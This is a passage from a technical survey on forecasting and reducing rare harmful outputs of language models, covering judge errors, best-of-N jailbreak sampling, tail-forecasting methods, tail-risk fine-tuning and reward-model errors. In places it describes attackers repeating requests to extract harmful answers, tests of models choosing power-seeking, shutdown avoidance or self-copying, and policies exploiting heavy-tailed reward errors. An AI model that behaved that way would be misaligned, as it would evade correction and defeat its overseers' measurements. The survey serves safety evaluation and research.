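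A judge's false positives increase the number of answers needed, even when its FPR is known exactly. To test whether failures are rarer than some limit, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces the limit with the rate that the judge would report at that limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, an FPR of 1 in 1,000 and a TPR of 90%, that rate is 0.109%, and the evaluator has to distinguish it from the 0.1% that the judge would report if there were no failures. That takes roughly half a million answers, compared with 30,000 failure-free ones for a perfect judge.

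It is usually easier for people to read the flagged answers. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the 3.13 million answers from one model would include about 3,000 false alarms, which a small team could read. Importance sampling makes this check more important. A refusal is usually more likely under the original model than under the less safe variant, so its weight tends to be above 1. One wrongly flagged refusal among 500 answers would then raise the estimate by at least 0.2 percentage points, which is 20 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

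Reading flagged answers does not uncover the harmful ones that the judge misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failures in a deployed system for handling transactions. At that detection rate, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 50,000. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the true rate, and only human labels can help.

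### Is "at least one failure in 10,000" a fair headline?

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is a fair estimate of the share of these requests that would draw at least one answer the judge calls harmful if each were sent 10,000 times. It would be misleading as a failure rate, because models with very different average failure rates could produce the same 74%. One such model fails once in 7,400 answers on every request, an average failure rate of about 0.013%. Another always fails on 74% of requests and never on the rest, which gives an average of 74%.

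One reason to study rare answers is that large services answer billions of requests, and a person with a script can repeat one request thousands of times at little cost. This matters most when one harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe. Even then, the person has to recognise the useful answer. They can easily discard thousands of refusals, but telling correct instructions from plausible wrong ones may require expertise they lack.

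For ordinary misuse, such as writing a deceptive email, the average rate over the requests people actually send is more informative than the headline figure, because the harm grows with the number of harmful answers. The headline figure also stops being useful near 100%. Llama-3.2-1B is already at 99.5%, so it could become many times more dangerous without a noticeable change in the figure.

Success rates are most misleading when compared across different numbers of answers per request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study used the best of 392 answers per request for its own attack but only one answer for the rival. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

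Reporting both the average rate and the at-least-one share at several sample sizes would avoid most of these problems, and it need not take many answers. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses 50 answers per request to predict the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 answers. Its average error was 2.3 percentage points, against 14.1 for a simpler method. With 200 answers per request, the errors fell to 1.3 and 5.5 points. An evaluator on a small budget could therefore publish a curve instead of a single point, although the judge's mistakes would affect the whole curve and would matter more as the number of answers grew.

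## Experiments that forecast the worst of many inputs

Repeating one request measures the tail of a model's answers to that request. A deployed model also receives a huge variety of inputs, and the most dangerous one may be a prompt that no evaluator thought to try. A company might test a few thousand prompts before release and then process billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. (This is Erik Jones of Anthropic, not the economist whose models of extinction risk appear earlier.)

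### A straight line through the ten worst inputs

Suppose an evaluator samples one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, and every answer is a refusal. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the answers provide little other useful information. One prompt might have had a 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance, even though both drew refusals. The highest of these elicitation probabilities give some idea of how high the probabilities for untested prompts might be.

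Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution from extreme value theory:

1. Draw a test set from the same population as the deployment inputs, and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each input.
2. Convert each $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and work out the share $S$ of inputs that each one represents. In a test of 1,000, the highest score stands for the worst 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest for the worst 1 in 100.
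4. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to rarer inputs.

Here $a$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of the line, not the tail index and severity weight of earlier sections. The score rises with the probability, from −1.5 at 1% to 0.4 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. Every score converts back to a probability below 100%, so the extrapolation cannot give an impossible probability.

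To forecast the worst of $n$ inputs, set $S = 1/n$ and solve for the score:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = \exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

(The paper prints $\ln n - b$ by mistake.) With $a=-4$ and $b=-11$, the forecasts are as follows.

| Number of inputs | Score of the worst input | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.60 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | −1.02 | 6% |
| 10,000 | −0.45 | 21% |
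| 1 million | 0.70 | 61% |

An evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts like these would probably find none that works more than half the time, but the line predicts that a million prompts will include one that does.

The straight line assumes that the scores have an exponential tail, with the shape $\xi$ fixed at zero. Jones and colleagues defend this choice by analogy with the scaling laws of language models, in which prediction error falls as a power of training effort. Searching through more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. Fixing $\xi$ means the analyst does not have to estimate it, but the forecast will be less accurate if the true value is not zero.

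### Three risk figures from one set of probabilities

Jones and colleagues use the extended line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ inputs.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when each of $n$ inputs gets one answer, which is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$.

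They can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose two hypothetical models will each receive a million inputs. Model E has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on each input. For one input in every 100,000, Model F has a 90% chance of failing, and it never fails on the rest.

| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 90% |
| Behaviour frequency, 50% threshold | 0 | 0.001% |
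| Aggregate risk | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 9 |

Model E looks safe on worst-query risk and behaviour frequency, though it is almost certain to fail. Model F looks safe only on behaviour frequency. Developers could fix F by blocking a handful of prompts, if they could find them, but E has no especially bad prompts to block. However, a person who finds one of F's bad prompts can use it repeatedly.

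The example with $a=-4$ and $b=-11$ shows a milder form of the same gap. If the line held for every input, the worst of 10,000 inputs would have a 21% chance of failing, but the aggregate risk would be 98%, because the small probabilities of many inputs add up. Only about 1 in 260,000 inputs would have at least a 50% chance of failing.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract a fact about how to make or use it. Jones and colleagues then calculated how likely four models were to answer each prompt with a specific sentence containing that fact. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, from before safety training.

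Calculating the probability of a fixed sentence takes a single pass through the model, so it is practical to test 100,000 prompts. But a model can reveal the same fact in many other words, so these probabilities are much lower than the real chance of a harmful answer.

The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores in each test, which they call the log-normal method. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

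| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | about 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method does badly because it fits a curve to the whole distribution, so the many ordinary prompts determine the forecast for the few extreme ones. Its forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically off by a factor of several thousand, compared with about six for the Gumbel-tail method.

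For worst-query risk, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for a general audience, gives 86%, which applies to forecasts for 90,000 prompts from tests of 900. If the average error across all the worst-query forecasts is 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must be wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

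A small error in the slope can cause a miss of that size when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the probability of a behaviour on the worst of 1,000 inputs is $10^{-20}$. The forecast for the worst of a million is then 1% with a slope of −3, but about 1 in 2 million with a slope of −6. If the probability on the worst of 1,000 is 6%, the same slopes give forecasts of 76% and 41%. The method is therefore more precise for behaviours that are already fairly likely on the worst test prompts.

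Much of the Gumbel-tail error came from which prompts happened to be in the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many random test sets, that error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, while the log-normal error fell only from 3.7 to 3.5. A developer with one test set doesn't get this benefit.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to real failures. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word from the harmful instructions. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that assumed the deployment would be no worse than the test. Checking for a key word is a crude measure, since a refusal can contain it too.

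The method also worked on inputs that were not attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error for behaviour frequency was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict how it acts.

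Comparing two tails was harder than these results suggest. In one test, forecasts were used to predict which of two models would write the single most effective attack prompt on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

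All these deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it holds that far.

### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out mathematically where the errors of the Gumbel-tail method come from. For the highest score in a deployment, they show that

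$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual} \approx T + C - G,$$

where $T$ is sampling noise, $C$ comes from curvature in the tail, and $G$ comes from rare kinds of input that the test set lacks. The approximation is good for exponential and similar tails. For Pareto tails, the part left over can be as large as the noise.

The noise $T$ has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale, and it usually pushes the forecast up because of how the method assigns a rarity to each score. The method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as the worst 1 in 1,001, but that score's true rarity varies between test sets and averages about 1 in 1,780 on a logarithmic scale. The gap is small for the tenth-highest score, which is plotted as 1 in 100 and averages 1 in 105. Because the method treats the top score as more common than it typically is, the line climbs too steeply and overshoots. A different plotting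 rule can remove this bias, but the scatter remains.

Because of the curvature $C$, a straight-line forecast overshoots if the scores level off as inputs get rarer and undershoots if they climb faster and faster.

The missing-input term $G$ can only make the forecast too low. Model F is an extreme case because about 99% of test sets of 1,000 inputs would contain none of its dangerous prompts. Every measured probability in those sets would be zero, so no method could predict F's failures from such a set alone.

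Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the forecasts on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The behaviour they forecast was a response that began with an offensive word, which is mild and easy to measure. They tried eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for all of them.

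In one example, chosen for its large error, the test set had 250 prompts and the deployment had 2,050, only about eight times as many. The worst deployment prompt had a 3.2% chance of drawing an offensive first word from the smallest Qwen3 model, but the forecast was about 0.05%.

### Why the two papers find opposite biases

Jones and colleagues found that only 34% of their worst-query forecasts were too low, compared with the 50% they expect from an unbiased method. The forecasts are biased upward by more than this comparison implies. Each forecast is a quantile, the probability exceeded by one input in $n$, and the worst of $n$ inputs would exceed even an exactly correct forecast about 63% of the time.

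This is consistent with the result for the eleven models, since noise raises the forecast and missing inputs lower it. In the Jones experiments, one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from a single set of instructions, and the researchers split them at random into test and deployment sets. The prompts were probably quite alike, so a test set would seldom lack an important kind, and noise would have the larger effect. Prompts from real users vary much more, so a small sample is more likely to miss a dangerous kind. The tail may also curve upwards. Either effect could outweigh the noise, and the results for the eleven models don't show which one did.

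*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, which appears to be an earlier version of Schwarzer and Niekum's paper, described over-prediction as the typical error and the safer one. That is true of the noise, but it would be risky to treat over-prediction as a safety margin because, as Schwarzer and Niekum argue in the later version, its size depends on the tail's shape and the numbers of inputs. Real deployments also resemble WildChat more than they resemble 100,000 prompts from one set of instructions.

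### Training a model to fail predictably

If the test inputs contain no information about rare inputs, a better forecasting formula will not help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

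A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When the researchers trained without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method prevents this by blocking any adjustment meant to raise an input's risk.

They tried it in two artificial settings. In a password game, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Especially effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. Their training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of about eight. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the other setting, a simulated agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained many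 traps. Their training cut the squared error by a factor of 14 there, but ordinary training for higher reward did about as well, with a factor of 15.

Part of the gain has little to do with a straighter tail. The main method lowered the highest leak probability in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude, to a level where the forecast's accuracy hardly matters. It also squeezed the scores closer together, which reduces the error whatever the tail's shape. In a harder version of the game, the squared error fell by a factor of 185, but the error corrected for this squeezing was five times larger than before training. Schwarzer and Niekum treat the correction only as a diagnostic, because there are other reasonable ways to make it.

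A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible gives stronger evidence that a tail can become more regular. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder game, or 3.5 after the same correction. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it cut the error by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training.

The training needs scores for a deployment-sized set of inputs, which forecasts are meant to avoid. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who can score one large set and then needs many forecasts from small ones.

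### The same model under different reference distributions

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same population. When the populations differ, a high quantile of the elicitation probabilities can change greatly even for the same model. Eshra and colleagues measured this effect with RareTrap, a method from September 2026 that applies subset simulation to language models. RareTrap needs only the model's responses, so it works on closed commercial models.

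RareTrap builds its reference distribution artificially. Each prompt starts as 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turns into 40 points in the space where a second model, the surrogate, represents tokens. RareTrap then picks the nearest token to each point. Small changes to the 200 numbers produce the related prompts that subset simulation requires. The prompts presumably read as gibberish, but each has a definite probability. Changing the surrogate gives a different population of prompts.

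Eshra and colleagues studied answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly, both of which are costly. When Qwen3-14B served as its own surrogate, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 answers had at least 440 tokens. The longest tenth of the next set had at least 645, and 33% of the set after that reached 20,000. The estimated share of answers that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or 0.33%, from 2,800 prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimates were 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings.

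The table gives the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer for five open models under two prompt populations.

| Model | Model as its own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's estimate differs by a factor of 59 between the two columns, while Mistral's moves in the opposite direction. Nemotron looks far worse than Mistral in the first column, but the second column reverses the ranking. Only the second comparison is fair, because there both models receive prompts from the same population. A third population could still produce another ranking.

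Small technical choices also affect the estimates. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, lengthening the prompts from 20 tokens to 80 lowered Qwen3-14B's estimate from 1.0% to 0.09%, though some of that difference may be noise. RareTrap agreed closely with direct sampling in all four comparisons, so the changes in the table are unlikely to be just estimation errors. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating any of these figures as failure rates in actual use.

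For misuse, the most important feature of the reference distribution is probably the share of attacks in it. Suppose every attack prompt is more dangerous than every ordinary one. The 99.9% quantile of the elicitation probabilities then marks off the worst tenth of the attacks if 1% of inputs are attacks, but the worst hundredth if 10% are. Raising the share of attacks tenfold has the same effect as looking ten times further into the tail, so two evaluators who report a 99.9% quantile may be describing quite different prompts.

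It may be impossible to detect such a difference from ordinary samples. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have very different extreme scores at a large enough deployment size. For example, if one input in a million is a new kind of attack, a test of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a billion will include about 1,000 of them. Attackers also adapt to the model, which the experiments of Jones and colleagues don't account for.

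Every prompt in the misuse experiments was an attempt to extract dangerous information, so their forecasts need converting before they apply to a whole service. The worst of 100,000 such attempts would correspond to the worst of a billion prompts overall if attempts made up one in 10,000 prompts, or to the worst of 10 million if they made up one in 100.

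## Training models against their worst outputs

Developers who find that a model sometimes gives harmful answers usually train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers a batch of prompts, and a second model trained to predict human preferences, called the reward model, scores each answer. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Ordinary RLHF trains a model to raise its average score. If scores run from −10 to 10, a terrible answer that appears once in 10,000 lowers the average by at most 0.002, so training does little to discourage it. Several groups have therefore trained models to raise the average score of their worst answers. They aim to make the tail less harmful, whereas Schwarzer and Niekum aimed to make it more predictable.

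### How the level enters the objective

Higher rewards are better, so the worst outputs are now in the bottom tail of the distribution. Papers on training usually give the tail's size, written $\tau$ here, so $\tau=5\%$ corresponds to CVaR at the 95% level.

The choice of $\tau$ can determine which model training favours. Suppose one model scores 10 on 95% of its answers and −10 on the rest, while another scores 7 on every answer.

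| Share of answers counted | Bold model | Cautious model | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 7 | bold |
| Worst 50% | 8 | 7 | bold |
| Worst third | 7 | 7 | tie |
| Worst 20% | 5 | 7 | cautious |
| Worst 5% | −10 | 7 | cautious |

To train on the tail, researchers use the same formula that made CVaR convenient in finance, with the signs reversed for rewards:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(R) = \max_\eta \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - R,\,0)\big] \right\}.$$

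Here $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a threshold. Raising $\eta$ by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, and the second term subtracts an extra $P(R<\eta)/\tau$ times that amount. These changes cancel when a share $\tau$ of the answers have rewards below $\eta$, so the best threshold is again the quantile.

The gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For the ordinary average, the gradient is

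$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average score. Answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely. For the tail average, the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[R\le\eta]\,(R-\eta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The multiplier $R-\eta$ is negative for answers below the threshold, and the indicator removes answers above it from the update. The update therefore makes bad answers less likely but treats adequate and excellent answers the same.

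In practice, the trainer estimates the gradient from a batch and uses the quantile of the batch's scores as the threshold. In a batch of 128 at $\tau=5\%$, the threshold is the seventh-lowest score. The seventh answer has a multiplier of zero, so only six answers contribute to the gradient, although all 128 take the same compute to generate.

| Share of answers counted | Answers with a signal in a batch of 128 | Batch size needed to put 128 answers in the tail |
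|---|---|---|
| Worst 40% | 51 | 320 |
| Worst 20% | 25 | 640 |
| Worst 5% | 6 | 2,560 |
| Worst 1% | 1 | 12,800 |
| Worst 0.1% | 0 | 128,000 |

The worst 5% of a batch of 128 answers is only about six answers. An average over six has a standard error about 4.6 times that of an average over all 128, so the updates become much noisier. The six may also have little to do with catastrophe. If a model fails badly once in 10,000 answers, only 1.3% of batches contain such a failure, and the worst 5% of every other batch consists of mediocre answers.

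### Fine-tuning on the hardest prompts

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied this objective to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on text continuation. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the other two were to continue Wikipedia comments and web text without toxic language.

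Training only on failures from the start would give the model few good answers to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore used the full batch of 128 for the first 30 updates, then dropped a steadily growing share of the best answers. The share they kept was at its target, 40% for film reviews and 20% for Wikipedia comments, only for the last 5% of training. Updates in the film review run used about 73% of the answers overall, so describing this as "trained at 40%" overstates how extreme the training was.

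The table compares this method with ordinary RLHF, using one training run for each row. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Training | Average reward | Reward on the hardest prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, film reviews | ordinary | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | tail | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
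| GPT-2, web text | ordinary | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| GPT-2, web text | tail | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

Tail training raised average reward but also increased perplexity by 4–5%. In three runs with GPT-2 on film reviews, reward on the hardest prompts rose from −1.16 (standard deviation 0.37) to −0.44 (standard deviation 0.51).

Training aimed at the tail surprisingly produced a higher average reward than ordinary training, which tries to maximise that average. Ordinary training may not have reached its best average. Another possible reason is that RLHF penalises moving too far from the starting model, and the rewards in the table leave out that penalty. If tail training moved the model further, it could have raised the reward while reducing fluency, which would fit the higher perplexity.

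Results on the "hardest prompts" also don't measure a model's worst outputs. For film reviews, these are prompts that the sentiment classifier scored at −2.5 or lower before the model wrote anything, so a model could do well on average over them and still occasionally produce a terrible continuation. The training has a similar bias, because it pools answers to different prompts, and the lowest-scoring answers in each batch tend to come from hostile prompts.

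Chaudhary and colleagues compared three levels, using only film reviews. As the level moved from the worst 40% to the worst 30% and 20%, the average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.74 and 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and 48.6. The comparison therefore shows how much fluency declined at more extreme levels, but they did not report whether the reward on the hardest prompts improved.

### One model with an adjustable level

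Liu and colleagues varied the level much more thoroughly in September 2026. They define the tail separately for each prompt, so it cannot consist only of answers to hostile prompts. During training, the model gives 32 answers to each prompt, so the worst 10% contains about three answers.

A small network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and level. At $\tau=10\%$, each answer above the predicted threshold pushes it up by one step and each answer below pushes it down by nine, so the threshold settles where one answer in ten falls below it. The language model also receives $\tau$ as an input. It has five small sets of adjustments to its weights, and another network mixes them according to the requested level. These additions increase the number of parameters by about 1%, and a developer can change the level without retraining.

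For comparison, Liu and colleagues used Chaudhary's method to train a separate model at each of five fixed levels. The table gives results for Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. The safety scores come from a model that rates the harmfulness of answers, and the film scores are the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment. The figure for the worst 80% is the closest to an overall average.

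| Share counted in training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Film, worst 20% | Film, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 30% | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Worst 70% | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable model, set to match the test | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

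On film reviews, training on the worst 10% of outputs instead of the worst 90% raised the score of the worst fifth by 0.37 but lowered the near-average score by 0.10. The standard deviations across five runs were about 0.25, so the drop might be due to chance. On safety, training at the most extreme level improved the tail score by almost three points without lowering scores elsewhere.

These figures need caution because some are inconsistent. For the model trained on the worst 50%, the average safety scores over the worst 40%, 60% and 80% of answers are 7.49, 8.87 and 9.10. These imply that answers between the 40% and 60% marks average 11.6 and those between the 60% and 80% marks average 9.8, but the second group should score higher by definition. Noise could explain part of the discrepancy if each test used fresh answers.

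Liu and colleagues repeated the safety comparison on larger models, with 2.8 billion and 8 billion parameters. All 20 scores for the fixed-level models are exactly 0.05 higher at 2.8 billion parameters than at 70 million, and 0.11 or 0.12 higher at 8 billion. Separate training runs would almost never differ by the same amount on every score, so the larger models add little independent support. A more extreme level plausibly helps the worst answers, but the size of the trade-off is still uncertain.

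Another test varied only the adjustable model's setting and always scored the worst 20% of its answers. As the setting moved from the worst 16% to the worst 46%, the safety score fell from 8.55 to 6.12. Liu and colleagues also give an example in which a user asks how to poison their boss, with one answer from each of four settings. All four answers are refusals, but the one at the 80% setting adds that such work needs a licensed professional's supervision. Because a user could change the setting to make the model less careful, Liu and colleagues recommend limiting it to a tested range for medical, legal and emergency uses.

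The most extreme level in either training study was the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues note that studies of energy systems often use levels between 10% and 1%. A limit on catastrophic harm might concern one outcome in a million, and neither study shows whether the same trade-off would hold for outcomes that rare.

### Sampling bad outputs on purpose

A model can only learn directly from bad answers that it produces, and it produces fewer of them as it improves. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) presents RePULSe, a method that trains a second model to imitate the first model's failures. RePULSe trains the first model to give the second model's answers less often, while ordinary training continues to raise the average reward.

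The second model aims at the distribution

$$\sigma(y\mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta R},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly low rewards attract it. This is a severity weight instead of a quantile cut-off. With $\beta=1$, an answer with a reward of −5 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a reward of 5. If the first model gives the bad answer once in 22,000 attempts and the good one otherwise, the second model should give it about half the time. Importance sampling corrects for the second model's errors in matching this distribution.

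Zhao and colleagues also tried a hard threshold, which counts only answers below a fixed reward. It did worse in limited tests, perhaps because a batch with no answers below the threshold provides no training signal for the second model.

In the simplest test of RePULSe, a small model completed "This man is a" with just two tokens, which made it possible to calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

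They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them hostile. An output counted as bad if its reward was below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. RePULSe has to sample from two models, so they gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates as the other methods.

The average here was the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a method could not gain by ignoring that penalty. For a given average, RePULSe produced fewer bad outputs than the alternatives, though with the smaller model this held only where bad outputs were already rare. It also appeared to resist an automated attack better, but that test used only ten prompts. Zhao and colleagues varied how hard training pushed against bad outputs, but not the reward below which an output counted as bad.

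The advantage depends on having enough computing power. With a weaker penalty, the models were still improving when training stopped, and ordinary methods that made twice as many updates performed better. A model that is already very safe also gives the second model few failures to learn from, and catastrophic risk would matter most in that situation.

### Guarantees for a chosen prompt or filter

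Training gives no assurance that the finished model's tail risk is below any particular limit. A developer can get that assurance by keeping the model unchanged and using a separate test set to choose a safeguard outside it, such as the instructions at the start of each conversation or a filter on the answers.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to choose a model's instructions by limiting their risk. The developer writes several candidates, runs each one on a test set and scores the losses. The method then calculates an upper confidence bound on each candidate's risk, which can be measured by the mean, VaR or CVaR. It keeps only the candidates whose bound is below a set limit, and the developer can pick the most useful of these.

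By the rule of three, showing that a quantile is within a limit takes about 300 test cases with none over the limit at the 99% level, and about 3,000 at 99.9%. When a developer chooses among 20 candidates, one might pass by luck, and the simplest correction for testing many at once roughly doubles both figures.

Bounding CVaR requires an extra assumption, such as a maximum possible loss $M$. After 1,000 cases without any loss, the loss rate could still be 0.3%, and each unseen loss could be as large as $M$. The bound on CVaR is then 3% of $M$ for the worst 10% of cases, 30% of $M$ for the worst 1%, and $M$ itself for the worst 0.1%, which is no lower than the maximum assumed before testing. Without a known maximum loss, a finite test can bound CVaR only under some other assumption about the tail.

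*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to filter answers using an automatic toxicity score. This score may disagree with human readers, so the method uses a set of human-scored answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the tail of the human scores within a limit. The method works for any weighted average of quantiles, including CVaR.

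The same idea can apply to sampling, without retraining the model. Liang and Yu's method from October 2026 uses their mixture of the mean and CVaR to steer an image-generating model while it produces each image. Their guarantee holds for a finite number of samples.

Guarantees of this kind usually assume that test cases are drawn independently from the same population as the cases in deployment, so they no longer apply if attacks are more common in deployment than in the test. *Prompt Risk Control* offers a correction for such shifts, but it requires an estimate of how much more common each kind of prompt has become, and it cannot account for attacks missing from the test set. The guarantee also covers the population as a whole, so a prompt that always produces a terrible answer can go unnoticed if it is rare enough.

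### Errors of the reward model in the tail

All these methods treat the score as a fair measure of harm. Critics can object that reward models are trained on few extreme answers and are least reliable on them, so a more extreme quantile may mainly train the model against scoring errors.

Rare false alarms can outnumber real failures in training, just as they can in a judge's counts. Suppose a reward model gives its lowest score to the one answer in 10,000 that is truly terrible, but also mistakenly gives it to one harmless answer in 1,000. These mistakes then make up 1% of the lowest-scoring 10% of answers, 10% of the lowest-scoring 1%, and 91% of the lowest-scoring 0.1%. Training against the lowest-scoring 0.1% would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless answers.

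Large scoring errors also carry more weight in tail training than in ordinary training. In the batch of 128 with six answers below a threshold of −4, suppose five score −5 and the sixth is a harmless answer misread as −100. The multipliers are −1 for each of the five and −96 for the error, so the error has 95% of the total weight. In ordinary training with a baseline of 3, where the other 127 answers are typically two points from the baseline, the same error has about 29%. A trainer can limit the effect of such errors by capping scores, say at −10, but the cap would also hide the difference between a bad answer and a catastrophic one.

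Tail training has an advantage, however, when the reward model mistakenly gives some answers very high scores. Suppose one model always scores 5.5, while another scores 5 on 99% of its answers and 100 on the rest, because the reward model overrates a garbled phrase. The second model has a higher overall average, 5.95, but a lower average over its worst 5% of answers. Ordinary training would reinforce the garbled phrase, but tail training would not unless the model used it in nearly every answer.

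*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how serious exploiting reward errors can be when those errors have a heavy tail. RLHF normally discourages this by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting version. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which compares the two versions' probabilities for each answer. Suppose the errors follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and minimum 1, and the model moves 0.1% of its probability onto answers with errors above a million. The average reward rises by about 2,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02. If the errors instead had an exponential tail with mean 1, the reward would rise by about 1,000 and the divergence would also be about 1,000, so the penalty could prevent the shift.

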